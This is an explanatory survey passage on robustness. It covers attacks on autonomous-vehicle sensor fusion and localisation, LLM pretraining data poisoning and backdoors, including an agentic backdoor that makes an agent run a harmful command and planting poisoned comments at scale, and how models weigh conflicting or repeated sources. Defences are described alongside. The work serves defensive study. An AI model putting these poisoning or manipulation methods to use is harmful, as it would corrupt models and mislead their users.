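Fusion may be a good defence if an attacker has to deceive two very different sensors. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether deceiving the camera alone was enough. They left the LiDAR data untouched and placed printed patterns, visible to the camera, on an object or in the background.

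Patterns on an object were effective against all six fusion models in the study, lowering the target's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. Patterns on the background, such as the road, were effective against two of the models and lowered their mAP from 0.824 to 0.353. These models combine camera and LiDAR features before detecting objects, so an error in the camera features can spread to the combined features.

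The camera is usually the less important sensor in such models. BEVFusion-PKU, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues disrupted with a pattern on the road, keeps 83% of its score on nuScenes-R when all the camera images are blank. The two models that were vulnerable to background attacks kept only 43% of theirs under those attacks. The datasets and conditions differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they show again that an audit has to replace inputs as well as remove them, because corrupted input from a sensor the model hardly needs can still do serious damage.

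The attacks date from 2023, and newer models may react differently. However, modality dropout does not address them directly, because the camera is still present and its images look normal apart from the pattern.

### Taking over a position estimate

A car also combines sensors to work out where it is. Baidu's Apollo system, for example, uses a Kalman filter to combine satellite positioning, motion sensors and a LiDAR locator, which matches laser scans to a stored map. The system rejects readings too far from the filter's prediction. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied what happens when an attacker falsifies only the satellite signal.

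Fusion helped limit the error. Even when the researchers searched for the most damaging false signals, 71% of the results moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres, and it would take an error of more than 90 centimetres to drive the vehicle off the road. But a few results moved the estimate by over two metres, and in all of these the error grew exponentially.

Shen and colleagues call this a *take-over effect*. It begins when the filter is unusually uncertain, for example because of sensor noise, and so moves its estimate further towards each new reading, including a false one. Once the estimate is far enough off, the correct LiDAR locator appears to be the faulty sensor. Suppose the expected variance of the LiDAR residual is 0.04 square metres. When the estimate is 0.4 metres wrong, a correct LiDAR reading scores 0.4²/0.04 = 4, which is above the common limit of 3.84, so the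 filter rejects it and has nothing left to correct the estimate.

The FusionRipper attack waits for such a period. Given two minutes and the best settings for each of six recordings of real driving, it had success rates of at least 97% for simulated departures from the road and 91.3% for simulated moves into the wrong lane. With settings that an attacker could find in advance, the average rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Most of the tests used one version of one system, so the rates may not apply to today's vehicles.

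The filter is vulnerable because it compares each sensor with an estimate that the attacker has already moved. Comparing the satellite and LiDAR positions directly would reveal the growing disagreement, but it would take a third source to show which one was wrong. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using lane detection, since a camera can show whether the car is leaving its lane and false satellite signals don't change the image. This depends on visible lane markings, so the car would need another check where there are none.

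### Certificates for several sensors

The defences described so far have only been tested, so a new attack could defeat them. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence with a proof of robustness. It makes many reduced copies of an input, each containing a few randomly chosen elements from every modality, such as video frames and audio samples. The model classifies each copy, and the most common answer becomes the final prediction.

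Suppose modality $i$ has $n_i$ elements, each copy keeps $k_i$ of them, and an attacker changes $r_i$. The probability that a copy contains no changed element is

$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

The attack can affect at most a fraction $1-q$ of the copies. As with single votes, each affected copy can at worst switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the attack cannot change the answer if the winner leads by more than $2(1-q)$.

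In a test on recognising emotions, each recording had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each copy kept 5 of the video frames and 1,000 of the audio frames. If the attacker changes eight frames of each kind, the chance $q$ that a copy contains none of the changed frames is about 0.61, so the winning answer needs a lead of 78 percentage points. Wang and colleagues could certify the correct answer for more than 40% of the recordings, while an earlier method that sampled from video and audio as one pool could certify none.

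With ten changed frames of each kind, the share of recordings that could be certified fell to zero. The required lead is then about 93 points, but the test used only 100 copies per recording. At the paper's confidence level, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies proves only that the true vote share is above about 91%. Using more copies should therefore allow some recordings to be certified, but it would require more computation.

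The method also lets a designer keep fewer elements from the modality that is easier to attack. In a test on road images, doing so improved the guarantees when the attacker could change more of one modality than of the other.

The certificate covers only a limited number of changes within each sensor. If an attacker controls the whole camera, every copy contains corrupted frames, so $q$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Certifying against the loss of a complete sensor requires a different design, such as three separate models that each use one sensor and vote on the answer. A unanimous vote then has a gap of three, and one corrupted sensor can reduce it by at most two, so the answer stays the same. Two sensors aren't enough, because corrupting one can turn a unanimous vote into a tie.

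Separate models lose much of the benefit of fusion. The camera-only detector in the nuScenes-R comparison scored about half as high as the fusion models on clean data, so its vote would often be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to use the fusion model for normal driving and the separate models as a check, and to slow the car when they disagree about something in its path.

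## Limiting what one training example or data supplier can do

Unlike a car, which has a handful of sensors, a language model learns from millions of web pages, and almost anyone can publish one. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published evidence that, for at least one kind of attack, a few bad pages can affect a model despite the much larger amount of good text it learns from.

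### 250 documents

The attack plants a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

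The researchers trained 72 models, three for each of 24 combinations. Half of the models, including all of the larger ones, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. At that ratio, the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and trained on half or twice that ratio.

No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

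The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, and it would be ten times as many for a model trained on ten times as much text. If 250 documents are always enough, collecting more data doesn't protect the model and gives the attacker more places to publish. The corruption budget for training text should therefore be a number of documents, not a percentage.

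A likely reason is that no clean document mentions the trigger. Clean text can outweigh a false claim about Mount Everest, but only the poisoned documents provide evidence about what follows the trigger phrase. The phrase is therefore a data void in the training data.

The percentage of bad training data still matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when a share $\varepsilon$ of their training tokens was bad. This damage roughly followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies and did not test for backdoors.

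Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, though, and fairly harmless. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic *post-training*, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says in its own account that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data, since someone with one guaranteed page could make that page longer.

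### Getting into the data and surviving training

Two studies from 2026 examine those gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would reach a training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section, the text-extraction software kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the usual filters. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13%.

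At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the training data. That is too many to do by hand but realistic with automation. The estimate depends on one openly published filtering process, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show.

The evidence on post-training is mixed. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, the text raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only about 3 points remained after fine-tuning. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

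Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor that made an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer) run a harmful command. The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, a 0.6-billion-parameter model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, and a 4-billion-parameter model did so on 93%. Perhaps fine-tuning shifts a model's general preferences but leaves a backdoor intact because the fine-tuning data never contain the trigger. Neither study tested this explanation.

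The study by Hu and colleagues also suggests that 250 documents are not always enough. With a different trigger, cutting the poisoned data from 0.1% to 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%, with one run at each level. So ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish rarely produced this more complicated behaviour. But developers can't rely on such failures, because a different attack design might work better.

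### Partition and vote

Filtering out every poisoned document is hard when so few are needed, and influence functions can't reliably pick out a single bad document either. Another option is to limit how much of the system each document can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by training many separate models:

1. Assign each training example to one of $k$ parts with a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the example's content into a number from 1 to $k$.
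2. Train one model on each part, using a procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
3. Give a new input to all $k$ models and return the most common answer.

Adding or deleting one training example changes one part, so it changes one model and at most one vote. The vote-margin certificate from the section on aggregation rules therefore applies. Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16. Nine poisoned examples could switch at most nine votes, which would produce a 25 to 25 tie. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains that the method breaks ties by a fixed order of the labels. The winning label therefore survives nine poisoned examples if it comes before its rival in that order, or eight if it comes after.

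These numbers refer to added or deleted examples. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one addition, because its hash may change and put it in another part. A certificate for nine additions or deletions therefore covers only four altered examples.

The hash matters because it assigns each example to a part independently of the others. If the designer instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, adding one example at the start would move all the later ones into different parts, and every model could change.

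The certificate also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it still holds when an attacker adds the trigger to the input at test time, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

### What the vote costs

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only against nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The two training sets are similar in size, at 60,000 and 50,000 images, and the difference comes largely from how much data each task needs. A prediction can survive 500 changed votes only if the winning class leads by about 1,000, so there must be at least 1,000 models, trained on an average of 60 digits or fewer. A model can learn something useful about digits from 60 examples, but hardly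 anything about photographs of animals and vehicles.

The lethal dose conjecture turns this into a general rule. If a task needs at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to $N/n$. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general. If it's true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

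*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes some improvement within that factor by letting each part feed several models. For example, a designer could make 150 smaller parts and train 150 models on three parts each, so that each model still uses a fiftieth of the data. If the models vote 102 to 48, the gap is 54. One poisoned part reaches three models and can shrink the gap by six, so nine parts could again force a tie. But some of those models may already vote for the rival, and corrupting them doesn't help the attacker. The certificate can take this into account and cover more poisoned examples, though training takes three times as much computation as with 50 models.

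In the basic method, training 50 models on a fiftieth of the data each needn't take more compute than training one model on everything, but using them does, because every question has to go through all 50. The loss of clean accuracy is usually a bigger problem. The largest model in the 250-document study has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 50 parts leaves 5.2 billion per part, which by the same rule of thumb suits a model with 260 million parameters. Fifty such models would be a poor replacement for the large one. They would also rarely write the same sentence, so there would be no obvious way to count votes on free text. Partition and vote makes more sense for classifiers with a short list of answers, such as spam filters.

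### One supplier, one vote

A hash scatters an attacker's documents across the parts along with everyone else's. With 250 poisoned documents and 50 parts, each part receives five on average, and there is about a 72% chance that every part receives at least one. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models can't be certified against 250 poisoned documents. Certification would take more than 500 models, with all or nearly all in agreement.

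Splitting the data might still stop the backdoor in practice, because five documents per model is far below the 100 that failed to implant it in the experiments. But an attacker who knew about the split could respond by publishing more documents, and no certificate would rule this out.

When the documents come from one supplier, hashing the supplier's name instead of each document solves the problem, because all of that supplier's data then land in the same part. The supplier can change at most one vote, however many bad documents it delivers, so the 34-to-16 result holds against eight or nine corrupted suppliers.

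The parts may then differ greatly in size, and a model trained mainly on one hospital's patients may do badly on patients from other hospitals. A Sybil attack can still get around the grouping, because someone with 250 domain names counts as 250 suppliers unless the developer traces them to one owner. Planted comments are even harder to group, because they appear on honest people's sites. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main page during text extraction. A developer could go further and put all anonymous comments from every site into a single part.

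### Scoring suppliers against a trusted set

Partition and vote gives a careless supplier's model as much say as a careful supplier's. If the developer has a small dataset that is known to be good, it can show which suppliers deserve more weight. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each supplier's data with such a trusted set using a score called the discrepancy:

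$$d_i = \max_h \big|\,\text{error}_i(h) - \text{error}_T(h)\,\big|.$$

Here $\text{error}_i(h)$ is the error rate of a model $h$ on supplier $i$'s data and $\text{error}_T(h)$ is its error rate on the trusted set. The maximum is over all models of the kind the developer plans to train. A high score means some model does well on one dataset and badly on the other, so training on the supplier's data could be harmful.

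For yes-or-no labels, one can estimate the score by flipping all the labels in one of the two datasets and training a model on both together. If the datasets agreed before the flip, they now contradict each other, and no model fits both well. If the supplier had reversed its labels, the flip makes the datasets agree, so a model fits both easily and the score is high.

The method then chooses the suppliers' weights $\alpha_i$, which are at least zero and add up to 1, to minimise

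$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from supplier $i$. The first term favours suppliers that resemble the trusted set. The second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible, which reduces random error. The setting $\lambda$ controls the balance, and the developer chooses it by testing on held-out portions of the trusted set.

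Suppose the trusted set and suppliers A and B each have 100 examples, with scores of 0, 0.05 and 0.40. With $\lambda = 1$, the trusted set gets 69% of the weight, A gets 31% and B gets nothing. With $\lambda = 10$, B gets 18%. A very high $\lambda$ gives every example equal weight, and a very low one gives all the weight to the trusted set.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested this on reviews of 957 Amazon products, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For each product, they used 100 of its own reviews as the trusted set and treated every other product as a supplier of 100 more.

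| Method | Average error |
|---|---:|
| Weighted suppliers | 28.9% |
| Each supplier's data rescaled, then merged | 29.8% |
| Trusted set only | 30.1% |
| All data merged | 31.2% |
| Medians of separately trained models | 32.5–32.9% |

The gain over the trusted set alone is only 1.2 percentage points, and rescaling each supplier's data alone gives a quarter of that gain. But these reviews differed because people describe books and USB drives in different words, not because anyone had corrupted them.

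The method helped more clearly in a test with deliberate corruption. The researchers split animal photographs into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the trusted set and corrupted some of the other 59, for example by shuffling labels or blurring images. With 50 groups corrupted, weighting was significantly better than merging all the data in 468 of 510 comparisons and better than the trusted set alone in 442. It was never significantly worse than either. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as the trusted set alone, which is the best result that could be expected.

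The method can learn with more than half the data corrupted because the trusted set identifies which sources to believe, even if they are a minority. A median or a majority vote is reliable only when most sources are honest.

### What the score can miss

The discrepancy measures average error, so it is poor at finding backdoors. If a supplier poisons 1% of its examples, the error rate of any model on that supplier's data changes by at most one percentage point, and so does the score. With a trusted set of 100 examples, random variation in a 30% error rate is about 4.6 points. A supplier could therefore hide 250 poisoned documents among 25,000 good ones without a noticeable change in its score.

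Data that are poisoned throughout can still look harmless when tested alone. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael.

None of the lists contained German, and a second model trained only on them never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the second model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

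Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data alone doesn't teach the model to connect German with the name in particular, because the task and the name always occur together. The clean lists show the same task without the name, and the model can learn the connection from this contrast. Adding good data can therefore cause a supplier's bad data to take effect, so a developer also needs to test the model trained on the final mixture.

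### Without a trusted set

Sometimes no trusted set exists because the suppliers' data are all anyone has. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that learning is still possible if fewer than half of the suppliers are corrupted. The method calculates the discrepancy between every pair of suppliers, keeps those that are close to at least half of the others, and trains on their data. Krum compares machines' updates in a similar way.

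Suppose four of nine suppliers are corrupted. Each honest supplier is close to the four other honest ones, which is half of the remaining eight, so the method keeps it. A corrupted supplier has only three other corrupted suppliers to match, so it can stay only by also being close to an honest one, and then its data can't do much harm. If five are corrupted, they can all stay by being close to each other, and the method may remove the four honest suppliers instead. A trusted set helps by adding information about which group is honest, which can't be determined from the suppliers' data alone.

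The proof assumes that all honest suppliers draw their data from the same population, so, as with Krum, an honest supplier with unusual data could look corrupted. The theory also doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and finding the largest difference between two datasets is much harder for a large neural network than for the simple linear models in the 2019 experiments.

### Why the source labels matter

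The same paper proves that no method can be fully robust if it first merges all the data and discards the record of who supplied what. Suppose ten companies each supply 1,000 labelled emails for training a spam filter. Eight are honest, and each of them has 20 emails from a certain bank, correctly labelled as genuine. The other two each supply 80 emails from the bank labelled as spam. The merged dataset has 160 genuine and 160 spam labels for the bank, and no calculation on those labels can settle which is right. If each label keeps its supplier's name, a method can count suppliers instead of labels, and eight of the ten label the bank's emails as genuine.

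More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two counts grow together. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the suppliers is corrupted, Konstantinov and colleagues show that an attacker can, for some tasks, push the error of any merge-first method above

$$\frac{\alpha}{8(1-\alpha)}$$

with a probability of more than 5%, even though a perfect model exists. For two corrupted suppliers out of ten, this is about 3%. The true damage may be larger, since the formula is only a lower limit.

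Recording which supplier sent each example helps only if each supplier provides enough data to judge. If every supplier sends a single example, the record adds nothing. The paper proves that when a fixed fraction of suppliers is corrupted, the error can approach the best possible level only if the number of examples per supplier grows, no matter how many suppliers are added.

Web text is close to this bad case, because it comes from a huge number of sites, most of which contribute little. Grouping pages by owner or publisher gives each source more data. But the developer has to record each page's origin when collecting it, since the merged text may not show where it came from.

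## How language models weigh conflicting sources

When a language model reads several web pages before answering, each page may include its author's name, which merged training text often lacks. But nobody has specified how the model should combine the pages, so researchers have to infer how it does so from its answers. Four studies from 2026 change one feature of the evidence at a time, such as who wrote it or how often it appears, and record how the models respond.

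### Who wrote it, and how often it appears

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, built 7,440 conflicts about invented people, places and organisations. Each consists of two tables that differ in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the facts are fictional, no model could have learned the answer in training. The researchers asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to choose between the two values, once without source labels and once with them. Their preference measure is the change in the probability of choosing table A:

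$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}).$$

Suppose a model chooses A with 50% probability when neither table has a label, and with 65% probability when A is labelled as coming from a government registry and B from a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. The researchers presented every conflict in both orders because many models favour the first or the second table regardless of what it contains.

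Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both named people and social media users. The combined ranking has government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. The preference for higher circulation disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models weren't just choosing the larger number.

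Relying on a source's label is a sensible default, but it offers little protection if the page's author writes the label. The test used invented agencies and newspapers, and their names alone shifted the models' answers.

Repetition had a larger effect. The researchers put one government table against a social media claim that appeared in three different ways.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift towards it |
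|---|---:|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |

All 13 models stayed with the government's claim when the prompt contained one table supporting the social media claim, but switched when it contained two, even when both tables came from the same user. Posting the same thing twice adds no evidence, so the claim still has effectively one source. A second user might add some evidence, but naming a second user on the existing table made little difference. The models were responding mainly to the number of copies in the prompt.

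This fits Germain's guess that repetition kept him hot dog champion, but doesn't prove it, because the experiment used different models and exact copies.

When told to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition, the models showed less bias, but in most cases they did not return to the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better on Gemma-3-4B, the only model tried. A frozen copy of the model answered each question without repetition, and a second copy answered it with one of the tables repeated. Training penalised the second copy for any difference between the two answers. A smaller penalty kept its answers to ordinary questions close to the original ones. The training examples used only newspapers and named people as sources, while the test used government agencies, social media users and tables without a source. The results below also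 include a prompt that asks the model to consider credibility.

| Government table against | Version | Preference for government | Shift when the other claim appears twice |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A table without a source | Original | 29.6 | 45.9 |
| A table without a source | Fine-tuned | 21.5 | 9.6 |
| A social media user | Original | 3.4 | 33.2 |
| A social media user | Fine-tuned | 9.1 | 7.2 |

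Fine-tuning reduces the shift by 79% in the first comparison and 78% in the second. When the government is compared with a social media user, subtracting the shift from the preference puts the original model about 30 points on the side of the repeated claim and the fine-tuned model about 2 points on the side of the government. A single repetition therefore no longer reverses the ranking, but the remaining margin is small, and Schuster and colleagues didn't report the effect of a third or fourth copy.

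The forced choice also limits how far these results apply. The models picked an answer without reasoning step by step or writing an explanation, either of which might have helped them detect that two tables were identical. Deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, as the paper acknowledges, but paraphrased copies on the web are harder to find.

### Wording that adds no evidence

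The author of a page controls its wording as well as the number of copies. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel et al., 2026) tested whether phrasing alone makes a model more likely to accept a false statement. The researchers phrased each of 3,462 false claims, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if, after seeing the statement, it answered yes to the false claim and no to the true one. They left out facts the model had got wrong before seeing the statement.

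Across 16 models, the most persuasive forms included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to an authority and a tone suited to a small child. Questions, expressions of doubt and reports of somebody else's belief were less persuasive. It is reasonable to discount a claim when its author sounds unsure, but a command contains no more evidence than a plain statement, and anybody can add "according to the World Factbook" to a false sentence. "Suppose that London is the capital of France" also ranked high, though a model that then agrees that London is the capital may only be going along with the supposition.

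Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models accepted fewer false statements than smaller ones, but the Qwen3 models tuned to follow instructions accepted them at a high rate regardless of size. All the models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems. In the test, a user's statement conflicted with the model's own knowledge, whereas a retrieval system often has to choose between two documents. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with the same phrasings inside retrieved pages, where an attacker would put them.

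### Disagreement that the answer leaves out

A model can also leave a conflict between sources unresolved. Schuster and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with "Can't be answered" as a third option. This was the best answer when neither table named a source, because nothing in the prompt showed which value was right. Yet eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only one gave it a probability above 50%.

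In a longer answer, the model can also describe the disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to check whether it does:

1. Split the answer into individual claims.
2. Label each retrieved document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. Mark the claim as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.
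4. Calculate the share of claims marked as conflicting.

A second score measures how lopsided the disagreement is. For each claim, the score divides the number of documents that contradict the claim by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages these fractions over all claims. A claim that nine documents support and one contradicts contributes 0.1, and an even split contributes 0.5.

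A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. If some pages recommend a vaccine for everyone and others list exceptions, "everyone should have it" is a conflicting claim. Every page supports part of "most people should have it, but some allergies rule it out", so that claim is not counted as conflicting. A lower score therefore usually means that the answer reflects the disagreement.

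With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method found 90% of the conflicts in a test set of 2,293 examples and wrongly flagged about 2% of the examples without a conflict. Liu and colleagues then had three models each write 100 short reports from conflicting web pages.

| Model | Conflicting claims, plain prompt | With detailed instructions to hedge and note conflicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.2% |
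| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 55.8% |

The instructions made almost no difference. The scoring method may partly explain this. If a report attributes one view to page A and the opposite view to page B, the first scoring step can split this into two one-sided claims, and both count as conflicting. The reports may therefore be more balanced than their scores indicate, and a person should read a sample before anyone attributes the result to the model.

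Showing a model the conflicts it had missed was more useful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four models answered from retrieved pages, received a list of the conflicts and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. A prompt that asked the models to use evidence carefully, without listing any conflicts, produced part of this gain, so the list itself added 0.8 to 2.2 points. On questions with detected conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers on its second attempt and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

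In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several retrieved documents said that chewing was illegal too. An attacker could exploit this weakness because the method counts all documents equally. One false page is enough to mark a well-supported claim as conflicting, and several can make the false answer look like the better one. When Liu and colleagues had one model assess the documents' trustworthiness first, its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

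### Recognising the better source and using it

The source a model says it trusts more is not always the one it favors when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models to choose the more credible of two sources, without any tables, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 38 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was significantly opposed to the preference the model showed when it had to settle a conflict.

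Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated the two abilities more directly, using 500 fictional scenarios and 13 systems. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt lists eight earlier reports by each observer and what later checks found. One observer was right seven times, the other four. The researchers asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which location the evidence supported.

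They then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged. If the first observer supports location A and the second supports B, the *history-swap effect* is

$$\Delta = P(B \mid \text{second observer better}) - P(B \mid \text{first observer better}).$$

An effect of 100 points means the model always sides with the observer who has the better record, and an effect of zero means the records make no difference to its choices overall.

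The table shows five of the systems on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Everything except recognition is in percentage points.

| System | Recognises the better record | History swap | Independence, main test | Independence, separate test | Repetition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 17.3 |
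| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 | −2.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 | −23.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol were almost equally good at recognising the better record. Swapping the records completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices but had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's. The swap still had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when the researchers made the records easier to read by adding the exact counts to the prompt.

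A model can sometimes be right to ignore the observers' track records. The scenarios also include a trusted record of the earlier location, which can agree with the less reliable observer. An observer who is right seven times out of eight multiplies the odds of a claim by 7, while one who is right half the time leaves them unchanged. If the binder moves less than one time in eight, it is still more likely to be in its earlier location, even if the more reliable observer says it has moved. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't mark either choice as correct. But a system that is supposed to rely on its sources' track records can't use a model whose answers don't depend on them.

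### Two reports or one report twice

The independence columns show how much more readily a model accepted a reported state when two messages came from separate original observations rather than the same one. In the main test, the increase was 70 points for GPT-5.4, 55 for Claude Opus 4.7, and less than one for GPT-6 Sol.

In the main test, a model that weighed the evidence correctly could respond almost identically to copies and independent reports, so the lack of a clear effect doesn't establish that GPT-6 Sol can't tell them apart. Both observers had either a good record (seven out of eight) or a chance record (four out of eight). Under the log-odds weights from the section on reliability, two reports with chance records are worth no more than one. With good records, one report already gives odds of 7 to 1 if both states are equally likely beforehand, and a second raises them to 49 to 1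 without changing the answer. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 94 points between chance and good records. In a separate test with a different arrangement of messages, independence changed its choices by 42 points.

GPT-5.4's 70-point effect is also less reassuring because the model seems to count independent reports whether or not their sources are reliable. The paper's estimate of how the two factors interact implies that the effect was still above 60 points when both observers' records were no better than chance. An attacker might exploit this by making several pages look independent.

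The results in the repetition column only partly match the earlier finding that models favour repeated claims. Having one messenger repeat a report raised Claude Opus 4.7's acceptance of it by 17 points, barely affected GPT-5.4's, and lowered GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points. These models are newer than the ones Schuster and colleagues tested, and the scenarios here also state which observation each message comes from, so either difference could explain the result. A repeated report should count once, so both the 17-point rise and the 23-point drop are errors. If the drop also occurs with web pages, an attacker could discredit an honest claim by repeating it.

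### Changing which evidence the model uses

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether additions to the prompt could make a model use what it already recognised. They inserted text just before the final question in all 500 scenarios. It contained no new evidence and didn't reveal the answer. The history-swap effects were as follows:

| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
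| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The weighting principle was an instruction to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the reported events happened. It also ruled out counting repeated reports from one origin as independent support and letting the order of the text decide the answer. For the two larger models, the principle had a larger effect than restating or organising the facts. The smallest model still ignored the sources' records, but the principle raised the effect of independence in the separate test from 36 to 58 points.

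Prompts can also have unintended effects. With nothing added to the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B was 42 points more likely to choose a claim when it came later in the text. Adding only irrelevant text cut this gap to 16 points, and the full addition cut it to less than 2. But the full addition also changed the effect of repetition from +1 to −17 points, so the model went from treating repeated reports correctly to counting repetition against a claim.

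Only these three Qwen models received the additions, so a designer using another model would have to measure the effects again. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal these effects, because when a trusted record settled the question, all three models answered correctly every time, with or without an addition. A designer who wants a model to favour reliable sources therefore has to test separately whether it can identify the better source and whether its answer changes when the two sources trade places.

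## Building a question-answering system that one web page cannot mislead

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation puts the question and all the retrieved passages into one prompt. The model processes them as a single text, so any passage can change how the model uses the others, and nothing limits the size of that effect. A passage can contain a false claim or an instruction to give a particular answer (*prompt injection*).

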